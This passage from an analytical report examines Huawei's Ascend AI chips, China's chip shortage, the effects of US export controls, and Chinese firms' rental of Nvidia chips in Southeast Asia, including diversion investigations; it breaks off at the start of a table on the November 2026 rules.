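Huawei's CANN software has improved faster than its chip production. The company struggled to sell the 910C in large numbers to China's big private internet companies, even though the government encouraged them to buy Chinese chips. By March 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba were planning to order the 950PR after successful tests. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the companies were much happier with the 950PR's response speed and compatibility with CUDA, although it had only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C.

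The clearest example of a leading Chinese model running on Ascend is DeepSeek-R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Huawei's cloud business served it to customers, and Xu said that Huawei's research teams worked on the 910B and 910C until the end of April so that the chips could keep up with demand. Customers then sent Huawei many complaints and suggestions about Ascend. A chipmaker cannot do that much work for every customer.

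Huawei responded by opening CANN to outside developers. In a press release for the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Huawei (2026) said it had made all of CANN's software open source. It added that CANN supported PyTorch, the toolkit most AI researchers use, and Triton, a language for writing the small programs that run on accelerators. With the 950, Huawei also introduced a way of programming parallel calculations that resembles Nvidia's, so developers have less to relearn.

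DeepSeek has begun to do some of this work. On 30 September 2026 it published software components for Ascend, including a version of its library for multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers can call the library with much the same code they use on Nvidia's chips. They still have to tune and test a whole model on the new hardware, but they can reuse DeepSeek's solutions, and Huang fears losing this shared effort to Huawei.

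DeepSeek's TileKernels package, part of the release, supports Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's through the same interface, which should reassure Huang a little. If other developers do the same, Chinese models will run on Huawei's chips without becoming harder to run on Nvidia's.

Liao thinks CUDA already matters less to the leading laboratories than it did. Two years ago, he said, Huawei faced an enormous software barrier because academic researchers had learned on CUDA and PyTorch. Large models have since become so intricate that developers must write more specialised code to run them efficiently, and they increasingly use new languages that work on several makers' chips. He has an interest in saying this, but DeepSeek's code and ByteDance's orders support his view.

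There is much less evidence about training. Xu said that model makers had tested the 950DT with very good results and that many models would be trained on it from 2027. This was the seller's forecast for a product not yet available in volume. Huawei has shown that Ascend is a workable choice for running models, but it will not have shown that Ascend can replace Nvidia for the largest training jobs until a leading laboratory trains its main model on 950DTs.

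### China's chip shortage

Huawei contradicts Huang's statement that China has all the chips it needs. Xu said in September that Ascend was still far from meeting Chinese demand and that Huawei was shipping whatever it could produce. He urged Huawei's suppliers to expand faster. Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that the 910C had already sold out by late August and that Chinese chips could not fully replace the H200. Huawei might exaggerate demand to impress customers, but it has little reason to say publicly that it cannot meet that demand.

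Prices support Xu's account. Reuters reported in September that the quoted price of a 950PR card had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 yuan. Quotes for the 950DT, which customers could not yet get in volume, had risen 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). Part of the increase covers the rising cost of HBM, so Huawei will not keep all of it.

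At that price the 950DT is poor value by world standards. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which it would have matched the memory bandwidth per dollar of a B300 at $40,000. At $35,000 it gives a little over half as much. In China, however, an H200 server on the unofficial market costs about 750,000 yuan for each of its eight chips. A 950DT card costs a third of that and has half the H200's processing performance. The server price includes other parts, but Huawei's chip can still be a sensible purchase for a company that cannot buy Nvidia's at the normal price.

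The shortage became more urgent in November, when the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad. Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that Tencent warned it might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst, told Kok, Yew and Ng that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

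Tencent and Alibaba were reacting to American rules that both would like Washington to relax, but their warnings also suggest that Huawei doesn't have enough chips to spare. If it did, they could replace their rented computing power with Huawei's Ascend chips, at greater expense. The Institute for Progress had projected that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad by the end of 2026. If they lost that access, Huawei would need more than a year to replace the chips at Epoch AI's estimated production rate, even if it had no other customers.

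Other Chinese chipmakers can fill some of the gap, but their supply is also tight. Reuters reported in September that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller GPU maker, had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and had given ByteDance some chips meant for Iluvatar's own use. Ho expects the large internet companies to cope best because they invested early in their own hardware and data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

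Chips are also scarce outside China. Xu says China's bottlenecks are much the same as the rest of the world's, and Huang has said that Nvidia's customers get far less than they ask for. But those customers share a supply with about 25 times the processing power of Huawei's, and SMIC and CXMT cannot quickly make up the difference. Xu expects supply and demand to balance worldwide in about 2029, and somewhat later in China.

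Huang's statement is easier to defend if he meant only the Chinese state. If the armed forces and intelligence services wanted 50,000 Ascend chips, that would be about 3% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, and Beijing could have Huawei fill their orders first.

The shortage also weakens Huang's argument that refused Nvidia sales strengthen Huawei. Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so extra orders in 2026 bring it more money but add few chips to its output.

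### Ascend exports

Huawei exports very few AI chips. Xu said in September that the company had no plan to expand broadly abroad while it could not meet demand at home. It had tested systems with a few countries that badly wanted them and supplied very small quantities. Huawei has shown its SuperPoDs at the Barcelona trade fair and explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

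Huang said in May that Huawei had begun to compete with American companies abroad, but it does so only on a small scale. Xu said Huawei's foreign customers either cannot buy chips elsewhere or insist on a second supplier, and only sales to the second group could take business from Nvidia. For now, every Ascend chip that Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese companies already waiting, so large exports before 2030 would require either much faster production or longer waits for customers at home.

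## Whether the controls caused China's drive for its own chips

Chinese companies want more Chinese-made AI chips than Huawei and its rivals can supply. Huang blames American export controls for this, but his argument combines three claims: that the controls made China want independence from American chips, made Chinese companies buy local ones, and made China better at producing them. The evidence is strongest for the claim about purchases. China wanted independence long before the United States restricted AI chip exports, and other American rules have slowed Chinese production.

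### The state wanted independence before 2022

In 2014 the Chinese government set up the Big Fund, which had about 139 billion yuan to invest in chipmakers and their suppliers. A year later it published an industrial plan, Made in China 2025. Officials wanted Chinese producers to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The producers reached about 30%, with an estimated $150 billion in public money.

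Most of the enthusiasm for Chinese chips came from the state. CSIS reports that officials had pressed companies for decades to buy them, but that the companies held back because foreign chips were generally better.

American action against two Chinese companies gave Chinese businesses their own reason to worry. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The ban ended in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board, but other Chinese companies had seen how quickly they could lose American chips.

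In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that American suppliers can sell to only with a licence. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* notes that many in the industry say the current era of controls began that month. A 2020 rule stopped foreign factories that use American equipment from making chips designed by Huawei, and Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer.

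Huawei was already making AI chips by then. It had announced the Ascend 910 and the smaller Ascend 310 in October 2018, seven months before the US put it on the Entity List. An advanced processor usually takes years to design, so Huawei had almost certainly started before the ZTE ban. Cambricon, founded in 2016, was supplying AI processor designs for Huawei's phones by 2017.

The 2022 rules did not create China's wish for its own AI chips, though they may have strengthened it. Beijing was already increasing its spending before Washington restricted Nvidia. The second Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, 47% more than the first. The third raised 344 billion in May 2024, about as much as the first two together. That increase looks like a reaction to the controls, but it also continued the earlier growth.

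The change among businesses is easier to connect to the controls. After the American rules of December 2024, Chinese industry groups advised their members to be cautious about buying American chips (Caixin Global, 2024). Global Neighbours' *Four Things to Know About How the U.S.' Chip Controls Will Impact* quotes a person familiar with China's chip policy, who said that Chinese firms used to follow other countries' technology closely but the sanctions were "forcing us to find our own path".

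### Purchases of Chinese chips

Chinese makers' share of the market has risen in every period with IDC figures. The 2023 figures in this table come from Webull's *IDC*, a repost of the research firm's data, and those for the first half of 2025 come from China Daily (2026). The second half is the 2025 total reported by Khaleej Times minus the first half. In IDC's 2026 data, the Chinese share is between 47%, counting only the five largest Chinese makers, and 66%, counting everyone except Nvidia. It was probably just over 60%, since AMD had 4% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

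| Period | AI accelerators shipped in China | Chinese makers' share | Nvidia's main legal data centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | nearly 1.4 million | 14% | H800, until October |
| First half of 2025 | over 1.9 million | about 35% | H20, until 9 April |
| Second half of 2025 | about 2.1 million | about 47% | H20, under licence |
| First half of 2026 | 2.0 million | about 60% | H200, under licence |

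Only estimates of Nvidia's 2024 share are available. Bernstein put it at 66%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Biren, a Shanghai chip start-up, put it at 76% in its prospectus, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million*. Either figure leaves Chinese makers with at most 34% of the market.

The worldwide AI boom would have raised sales of Chinese chips even without any controls. Chinese makers shipped about 200,000 accelerators in 2023 and 1.65 million in 2025. If they had only kept their 14% share as the market grew to 4 million, they would have sold:

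0.14 × 4,000,000 = 560,000

Market growth therefore explains about 360,000 of the 1.45 million extra chips, or a quarter. The rest came from a larger market share, and the controls are only one possible reason for that. Chinese chips also improved, and Beijing told companies to buy them. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* lists Chinese policy, the expansion of data centres and the unstable supply of American chips, but does not separate their effects.

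The timing suggests that the first controls had little immediate effect. In 2023, the first full year under them, Chinese makers had only 14% of the market. Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800 for most of that year, so buyers had lost little. Chinese makers gained most of their share after October 2023, when the weaker H20 became the best data centre chip Nvidia could offer.

Cambricon's published accounts show a similar delay.

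| Period | Cambricon's revenue (million yuan) | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 | |
| 2022 | 729 | First AI chip rules in October; Cambricon put on the Entity List in December |
| 2023 | 709 | H800 sales stopped in October |
| 2024 | 1,174 | HBM controls in December |
| January to September 2025 | 4,607 | H20 licence requirement in April |

Cambricon's revenue fell slightly in the year after the first rules. It then earned about 989 million yuan in the last three months of 2024 and another 1,111 million in the first quarter of 2025, so the boom began before the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025. The rules of October 2023 may have caused the boom about a year later, since buyers had to test Cambricon's chips and adapt their software. But Cambricon had also lost access to TSMC when it went on the Entity List, so limited supply as well as weak demand may explain its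 flat sales in 2023.

Huawei does not publish separate revenue for its chip business, but demand for its chips appears to have risen around the time of the 2023 rules. According to TrendForce, major customers ordered at least 5,000 of one version of the Ascend 910B that year for delivery in 2024. Demand for the 910B then grew so much that Huawei planned to prioritize its production.

Some of those early buyers were state companies. One of them, the telephone operator China Mobile, issued two tenders for more than 9,200 Ascend servers. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites articles reporting that 85% of the chips in the computing centres China Mobile built in 2024 were Chinese. That share is far above the national average. A state company has political reasons to buy Chinese chips, so its orders are weaker evidence for Huang's argument than orders from a private company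 that turned to Huawei because it could not get enough Nvidia chips.

Comparing AI chips with simpler ones helps a little. CSIS says the move to local suppliers has been clearest in older, simpler chips, most of which American rules never restricted. Chinese companies bought more of these chips from local makers partly because the government told them to, partly because the local chips had become competitive, and partly because they feared future controls. So companies can turn to local suppliers without first losing access to foreign ones. But Chinese makers had 41% of China's AI accelerator market in 2025, compared with about 30% of its chip market as a whole, even though AI chips are much harder to make. Losing access to Nvidia's best products probably explains part of that difference.

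### Rules on chips and rules on machines

The American rules of October 2022 that restricted Nvidia's chips also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. They covered equipment for advanced memory and for processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and below, where smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, added their own controls in 2023.

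Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei more customers, while restrictions on machines and HBM limit how many chips they can deliver. Their sales can't exceed demand or output, whichever is smaller. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese companies want 1 million local accelerators a year if they can also buy Nvidia's, and 3 million if they can't. Chinese chipmakers can produce 2.5 million with free access to foreign machines and memory, and 1.5 million without it.

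| Sales of Chinese accelerators | Foreign machines and memory available | Foreign machines and memory restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips available | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Nvidia's chips restricted | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |

Restricting Nvidia's chips adds 1.5 million sales if China can import the machines, but only 0.5 million if it can't. Unmet demand leads to waiting lists and higher prices. Huang's argument fits the first case (bottom left of the table), while American policy since 2022 has been closer to the second (bottom right).

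Bernstein's analysis suggests that output has so far limited Chinese chipmakers more than demand has. Bernstein expected their share of AI chips to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027 as their chips improved and Chinese factories expanded production at the 7-nanometre generation. It wrote that factory capacity and advanced packaging were probably the main bottlenecks in 2025, but that supply might catch up with demand by 2027 and push prices down. That would strengthen Huang's argument, because Chinese makers would then need more customers to grow, and Nvidia's absence would provide them.

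According to CSIS, the limits on chipmaking machines have effectively kept China from making chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation. CSIS also notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the new rules applied for less than three months of that year, so they can explain little of the fall.

The restrictions have also given Chinese toolmakers more customers, much as the chip rules did for Huawei. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. They now supply 40% of the machines for etching and for depositing thin films. CSIS thinks much of the gain was in equipment for older chips, so it does little yet to help Huawei make its Ascend chips. City News Service reports that NAURA, a leading toolmaker, earns more than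 90% of its revenue in China, so putting it on the US Entity List can do little harm to its sales.

CSIS concludes that the controls may achieve what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. This is plausible for equipment, where purchases changed quickly after 2022. CSIS also cites a reported Chinese EUV machine, built by former ASML engineers with parts from older ASML machines, and an optical AI chip from a Shanghai university. Both are a long way from mass production, and it can take years to get from one working machine in a laboratory to dozens running reliably in a factory.

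Chinese chip designers have also struggled to get their products made. Xie (2025) wrote in *Survival, not scale* that start-ups were rushing to go public because private funding was drying up and the controls limited their access to tools and factories. Biren's revenue rose from 500,000 yuan in 2022 to 337 million yuan in 2024, even though the US government put it on the Entity List in October 2023. But it spent more than six times its revenue on research over three years, according to Caixin Global (2025).

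Investors then became much more willing to fund such companies. Two of Biren's rivals, Moore Threads and MetaX, raised 8 billion and 4.2 billion yuan in December 2025, and their shares rose by 425% and 693% on their first days of trading, according to Yicai Global. Facing little competition from Nvidia at home makes these companies more attractive to investors, so the chip rules probably helped them pay for research. Still, investors everywhere were paying high prices for AI companies at the time.

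### When Washington reopened sales

The US loosened its export controls twice in 2025, for Nvidia's H20 chip in July and for its H200 in December. If Chinese companies had turned to local chips only because the controls left them no choice, they should have gone back to Nvidia both times. If they kept buying Chinese chips, either the switch had become lasting or Beijing was enforcing it.

Chinese technology companies kept buying domestic chips in 2025, but pressure from Beijing was a major reason. Jon Peddie Research reported that these companies still had strong demand for Nvidia's products while the government warned them against the H20. Licensed H20 sales were tiny, and Chinese makers' share of the market rose from the first half of the year to the second. Local governments also had their own plans, such as Shanghai's goal of having 70% of the chips in data centres under Chinese control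 by 2027.

The H200 was a harder test because no Chinese company had a chip to match it. According to CSIS, officials encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and Chinese makers' share rose again in the first half of 2026. But buyers still paid high unofficial prices for H200s and ordered millions of Nvidia's workstation cards. Their preferences had changed much less than their purchases, so enforcement better explains the shift to Chinese chips, at least for training chips.

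Neither reopening isolates the effect of the American controls, because Beijing may have imposed its own restrictions in response to them. Officials who had watched Washington stop H20 sales in April 2025 had good reason to discourage purchases in August. If the controls provoked that policy, they were still raising demand for Chinese chips after Washington had loosened them. The controls mattered much less if Beijing had intended to close the market anyway, but shipment figures would look the same in either case.

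Washington also never restored the conditions of early 2022. It could withdraw the licences for the H20 and H200, and it still barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. A company that avoided the H20 and H200 might have acted differently if it could have counted on buying the latest chips for ten years. The general chip shortage makes the comparison harder still, because Chinese makers could have sold nearly everything they produced even if Nvidia's sales had recovered.

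A change in the opposite direction gives somewhat better evidence. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, Tencent began to consider moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Beijing had not recently changed its own policy, so the American decision is the obvious cause. But Tencent was only considering the move, and it didn't have to hurry. Chen Jing, the Chinese technology researcher, told the Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months.

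### Studies of earlier controls

The most convincing study of how export controls affect Chinese innovation is about a rule from 2007, which restricted sales to China of civilian products with military uses. American officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review and controlled the other 59. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Both groups lived through the same changes in the Chinese economy, so the effect of the rule is roughly:

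effect = (change at importers of controlled products) − (change at importers of dropped products)

The companies that lost their American supplies did not fully replace them from other countries, and their total imports of the controlled products fell by 55.4%. They raised spending on research and development by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. The Chinese suppliers that had sold them similar products increased their patent applications in the restricted technologies by 361%.

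These results closely match the process Huang describes, in which customers who lose an American supplier turn to Chinese companies that then improve, but they are weaker evidence about AI chips. Officials did not drop the 18 products at random, since they considered military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold the same goods. A patent application doesn't show that a product works, and the 361% rise was from a low base, because the suppliers' chance of filing any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Most importantly, the 2007 list covered many kinds of electrical and mechanical goods, whereas all advanced AI chips depend on a few factories and a few kinds of machine that Washington also restricts.

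*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts instead of patents. The three researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it, from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut a company's revenue by 58% on average, its workforce by 33% and its total assets by 36%. Revenue fell sooner at electronics and computer companies than in other industries.

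However, the sample is small and unusual. Most of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list lacked enough data. Each company needed at least three years of accounts after Washington listed it, which excludes companies that closed quickly and recent additions such as Biren, listed in October 2023. The data also don't show whether a company moved business to a new firm under another name, which would make its losses look larger than they were.

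The two studies are compatible, because a company can file more patents while its sales shrink. They also measure the effects of different controls. The Entity List cuts a company off from many American products it needs, whereas a ban on Nvidia's exports removes a competitor. Cambricon and Biren have faced both. Their growth suggests that an AI chipmaker can gain more from new customers than it loses from reduced supplies, but they are only two companies, and both started very small.

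Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) address the AI controls more directly in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, but they study software. They counted how often developers made their own copies of open language model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around major American policy announcements. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The rise was largest around controls on advanced chips.

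This fits the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards technology that Washington cannot take away. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another strong reason to copy open models at about the same time. A comparison with American developers cannot separate the two effects. Copying a project also takes seconds and is weak evidence of which chips a developer uses.

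Controls may also slow Chinese innovation by reducing the flow of foreign knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in the fields that US technology restrictions affected, compared with other fields. Patents include the details of an invention, so Chinese engineers had less American work to learn from at home, although they could still read patents filed in the United States.

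### A China without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how China's chip industry would have developed without them. The largest unknown is Beijing's plans. It had wanted Chinese chips since 2014 but had not stopped private companies from buying Nvidia's. It might eventually have stopped them once Huawei's chips were good enough, in which case the American controls brought the change forward by a few years. Records of what officials planned before October 2022, and of what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent planned to buy at the time, would help to settle this, but none are public.

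The answer also depends on which controls are removed in the comparison. If Washington had restricted only chipmaking machines and memory, Chinese companies would probably have kept buying mostly from Nvidia for some years, and Huawei would have had less money, fewer outside developers and the same trouble making chips. Compared with that policy, the controls on Nvidia's chips very likely helped Huawei, as Huang says.

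The answer is much less certain for a scenario in which none of the controls existed, including those on Huawei. TSMC made the first Ascend 910, and without the 2020 rule it could have kept making the chip's successors on better production lines than any in China. Huawei could also have bought HBM openly from Samsung and other foreign suppliers. It would have had to compete with Nvidia for every Chinese customer, but with better chips and far more of them to sell.

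## Chinese firms' use of data centres in Southeast Asia

Huawei has the most trouble replacing Nvidia in training large models, but Chinese companies have not had to do all their training in China. Until November 2026 they could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, and they did so on a scale that may rival Huawei's entire annual output. When Huang said that Nvidia had conceded the Chinese market, he was talking about sales to customers in China, which do not include these rentals.

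### Renting a chip that stays abroad

An operator based outside China buys servers containing Nvidia's chips and installs them in a place such as Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A Chinese company then rents some or all of them. Its engineers log in from Beijing or Hangzhou, upload their training data, train the model and download it. Nvidia's customer is the operator, and the chips never enter China.

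Distance matters little for training, because the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building. Only the data and the result have to travel. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second, downloading it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

The company can move the model to China in under 15 minutes and run it there on Huawei's chips. Renting abroad therefore suits Chinese officials' preference for using Nvidia's chips for training and Chinese ones for inference.

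IDC's market figures cover shipments to China, so they exclude these chips. A developer in Beijing may use Nvidia chips abroad without adding to Nvidia's share of the Chinese market.

### The law before November 2026

US export rules control goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that the rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau saw no export to a customer who runs a program on another company's machine, because that customer receives no chip.

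A company with a Chinese parent needed a US licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip anywhere in the world, and officials normally refused to grant one. But it could rent the same chip from a Malaysian operator without a licence, including Blackwell chips, which the United States has never let Nvidia sell in China.

American officials knew about the gap. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement came 18 months later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access to restricted technology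 over a network. The Senate had not acted on it by November.

Michael Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, concludes in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026) that leaving the gap open was "a policy choice, not a crime". That is fair to the companies that rented chips, but it is also a serious criticism of the policy, because Washington spent 2025 arguing over whether China could have the weak H20 while Chinese companies were free to rent much better chips in neighbouring countries. Parekh also cites a former Biden official, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the May 2025 decision mattered more than any sale to China.

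### Which companies rent, and how much

ByteDance appears to be the largest user. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that it was the main customer for about $2.5 billion of Aolani Cloud's hardware in Malaysia. ByteDance is also said to account for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, a data centre operator. Alibaba plans to use Nvidia-powered servers at a site in Senawang, about an hour from Kuala Lumpur, backed by the American investment firm BlackRock. *Jensen Huang’s affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China* (Sier, 2026) names Tencent as a third big user. Smaller developers such as Moonshot AI also rent abroad.

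At an assumed price of $50,000 per B300 chip, including servers and networking, the $2.5 billion Aolani figure would cover about 50,000 chips, with a combined TPP of 2.7 billion. Huawei would need almost 340,000 Ascend 950s to match that, and it may make only 320,000 of the training version in 2026. TPP overstates the B300's usefulness for training because it counts the chip's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use less in training. Still, one operator's hardware could plausibly provide as much computing power as a large part of Huawei's yearly supply of training chips.

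*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the New York Times examined 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and found that companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies connected with this business by the end of September. The count of data centres does not show how much of their capacity Chinese firms use, because a data centre with one Chinese customer may do most of its work for others.

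Nvidia's accounts show less of this use because they record the data centre operator as the customer. According to the Journal's article *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7% of its total. The China figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming and workstation cards, so it does not contradict the company's statement that it expected no data centre computing revenue from China.

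Culper Research, an investment firm, estimates that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year, including customers outside the country. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its estimate may well be too high. But it is close to the fifth of data centre revenue that China provided before the US export rules of October 2023. If Culper is roughly right, much of the business that Huang says Nvidia lost had moved abroad.

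### What Nvidia said about the rentals

Nvidia defended this business most directly in November 2026, when a representative told the Journal that America cannot win the AI race "unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". The statement repeats Huang's usual argument and does not mention Chinese customers. Huang's own statements about the region, where dated, mostly concern smuggling rather than Chinese firms' use of data centres there.

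Emont and colleagues still give Huang a large personal role. They write that he built a network of Asian partners who could serve Chinese customers "far from Washington", and that he lobbied hard to keep the route open. The lobbying fits what he did for the H20 and H200. It is harder to judge whether he designed the network for Chinese customers, since Nvidia was encouraging companies to build data centres almost everywhere.

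Parekh, citing the Journal's article, reports that Nvidia asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers' share below a limit that has varied between 30% and 49%, and to remove Chinese managers and investors. A limit as high as 49% makes more sense as a way to keep partners from depending on, or answering to, Chinese companies than as a way to deny China computing power. The request also shows that Nvidia knew who many of its partners' customers were.

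### Chips that ended up in China

Diversion means moving the chip itself to a buyer or country without the required licence, and it was illegal throughout. Renting chips in Johor is not diversion, though critics of Nvidia often discuss the two together. Large lawful orders from Southeast Asia can make unlawful ones harder to notice.

The best recent estimate of the quantity comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Data centre companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the total is:

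1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = 1,000,000 chips

That is within the wide range Feith gave the Senate for the end of 2025, but the two estimates use different units and dates, so they match only in rough scale. A million chips would be more than IDC estimates Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, says a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say a substantial portion went to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and by mid-November none of the three had been convicted.

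### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, partly to Chinese companies, a business that was lawful before November 2026. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. Nvidia officially approved it within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The United States and Singapore are investigating whether some of the chips went on to China.

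The US Commerce and Justice departments published an outline of their inquiry on 16 November 2026, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export violations |
| May 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
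| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect its sites and interview Alice Huang |
| Afterwards | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

Singapore's government confirmed that it had also investigated Megaspeed, over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

Reporters have found more than the governments have made public. The Journal saw business records that show Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's chips to companies in China, but the records do not show what, if anything, arrived.

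In late November, Bloomberg reported, based on regulatory filings, that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. A company she controls reportedly owns at least some of the chips (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). If the filings are accurate, somebody must have brought the chips in unlawfully, because Nvidia may not sell Blackwells in China. However, they could have come from a supplier other than Megaspeed.

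Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China. Reuters found that a subsidiary of Alibaba had lent money to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. The loan shows Megaspeed's close ties to a major Chinese customer, but Alibaba had an obvious lawful reason to finance a company that could rent it chips.

The New York Times reported on 1 December that Nvidia had sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting it on a "block list". If that is the "no sell" list of June 2025, Nvidia kept supplying a customer that it had decided to cut off and that American officials were investigating, though it may have been filling earlier orders. Huang could not recall the size of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed when House members asked him.

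Investigators have not publicly established whether Megaspeed diverted chips, how many it might have diverted, or whether anyone at Nvidia knew. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments promised action only against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

### Huang's acknowledgement

Huang reportedly told Congress in March 2025 that there was no evidence of Nvidia's accelerators being diverted to China. Deutscher notes that Singapore had just arrested several people on suspicion of smuggling them there. Huang was still joking about the idea at CSIS nine months later.

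On 1 December 2026 Huang changed his position under oath in a closed session with House members. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said afterwards that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". Two days later Huang said much the same to the Senate in public.

He conceded nothing about Megaspeed. His prepared remarks for the House session included the sentence "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." He can believe without contradiction that smuggling happened and that this customer had no part in it. But his denial carries little weight because it extends only to the best of his knowledge, and he could not remember basic facts about the account.

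Huang's earlier denial was also narrower than people remember, because "no evidence" covered only what Nvidia had seen. It was still a poor claim. Nvidia knew in March 2025 that Singapore was making arrests, and two months later the Commerce Department was asking Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. If Nvidia wanted to know how many of its chips had gone missing, it had good reason to start looking then.

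### The rules of November 2026

The Commerce Department released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology, but it applies to the same kinds of chips. The rule has three main parts.

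| Subject | What needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
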